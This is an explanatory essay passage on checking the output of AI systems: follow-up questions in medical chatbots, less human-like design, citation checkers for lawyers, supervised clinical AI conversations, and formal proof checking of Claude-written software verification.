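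In medicine, a follow-up question may be more useful than a percentage. Someone with a terrible headache who reads that a migraine is 70% likely may still go to bed. A question from the model about whether the pain began suddenly would show her which fact matters and supply the information the model lacked. The interviewing versions of SymptomAI in effect turned the model's uncertainty into questions. But this requires the model to detect that something is missing, and models' confidence often doesn't indicate that a question rests on a false premise.

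Less human-like design targets step 3. If people infer understanding from a machine's human manner, a plainer manner should weaken that inference. But the experiments described earlier give little reason to expect a plainer manner to reduce trust in what the machine says, since giving a chatbot a name, emojis and personal questions made no difference to how much people entrusted to it.

*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on what is lost when a language model seems less human. People practised difficult medical conversations with a simulated patient on video, run by one of two language models. They more often found the GPT-4o-mini version natural and human-like, and more often chose it for future practice, but their overall communication scores were virtually identical with both. So a developer might be able to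 make a product less human-like without making it less effective. Users would probably prefer a competitor's more human-like version, though, so companies may not do this voluntarily. The video avatar also contributed to how human-like the patient seemed.

Plainer design might affect users' attachment more than their beliefs, particularly with companion chatbots. Shevlin felt a duty to comfort a character he knew was software. A notice saying so would not have told him anything new, but a character that pleaded less might have helped.

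### Checking the answer

Step 4 rests on the assumption that a machine's lack of understanding leads to failures people won't expect. If an outside check catches those failures, users don't need to predict them. How well this works depends on which failures the check covers.

Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation that publishes court records, offers a free tool that checks citations against more than 18 million in its collection. The tool catches invented cases, but it can't show whether a real case supports the point for which a lawyer cites it, so somebody has to read the case. Lawyers use other services, called citators, to see whether a later court has overturned a decision. Noticing a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client. The automated checks therefore cover the errors that are already becoming rarer, and people still have to find the rest.

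Having people supervise medical AI is also expensive. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur and Li, 2026) describes a clinic where 100 patients discussed their symptoms with an AI system before seeing a doctor, while a human supervisor watched every conversation. No supervisor had to stop a conversation, and independent raters found the system's diagnoses and plans similar in quality to the doctors'. These results are encouraging, but 100 conversations without an emergency stop only rule out, with 95% confidence, a stop rate above about 3%. A service with a million patients would need a much lower rate or a great many supervisors.

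Mathematics and software allow a far stronger check. Anyone told that 8,051 is 83 × 97 can multiply the two numbers to check, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess. A formal proof makes this kind of check possible for much more complicated claims. The author writes every step in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. If the author hallucinates a step, the checker rejects it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker is a small program that people have verified, so it is virtually impossible to get it to accept an invalid proof.

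In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used this method on 123 widely used software libraries, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes. Programmers normally look for faults in these libraries by testing them on huge numbers of random inputs. But there are about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of 100 bytes, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction. Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs that cover every input up to a set size, in some cases after fixing bugs.

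For example, reading past the end of a list is a common security hole, and a proof can show that a program never does it. The proof first shows that the program's position is inside the list before the first read. It then shows that if the position is inside the list before any given read, the program either stops or moves to another position inside the list. It follows that no read goes past the end, however many reads there are.

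Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need almost six years to get through them, but nobody has to, because a proof checker verifies them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting that Claude's work is sound, but that can't make a false step pass the checker. Formal verification used to be so slow that few projects used it. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying the core of one operating system, seL4.

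People still have to check what the theorem says. Some of the October proofs show, for example, that single-threaded test programs for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. A library with such a proof could still compute the wrong answer, or fail when several parts of a program use it at once. The proof also relies on a description of how the chip behaves, which may be wrong.

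Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project in which an error in the trusted base, the definitions that everyone takes for granted, made a theorem weaker than the researchers intended. A proof checker can't detect this kind of error, because the proof of the weaker theorem is still valid. The team found most of its problems only after building a tool that helped people inspect the work.

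Most of what people ask chatbots can't be put as a statement exact enough to prove. A programmer can define "never reads past the end of the list" in a few lines, but nobody can define "this patient can safely stay at home" that precisely. Someone who can examine the patient still has to check that answer.
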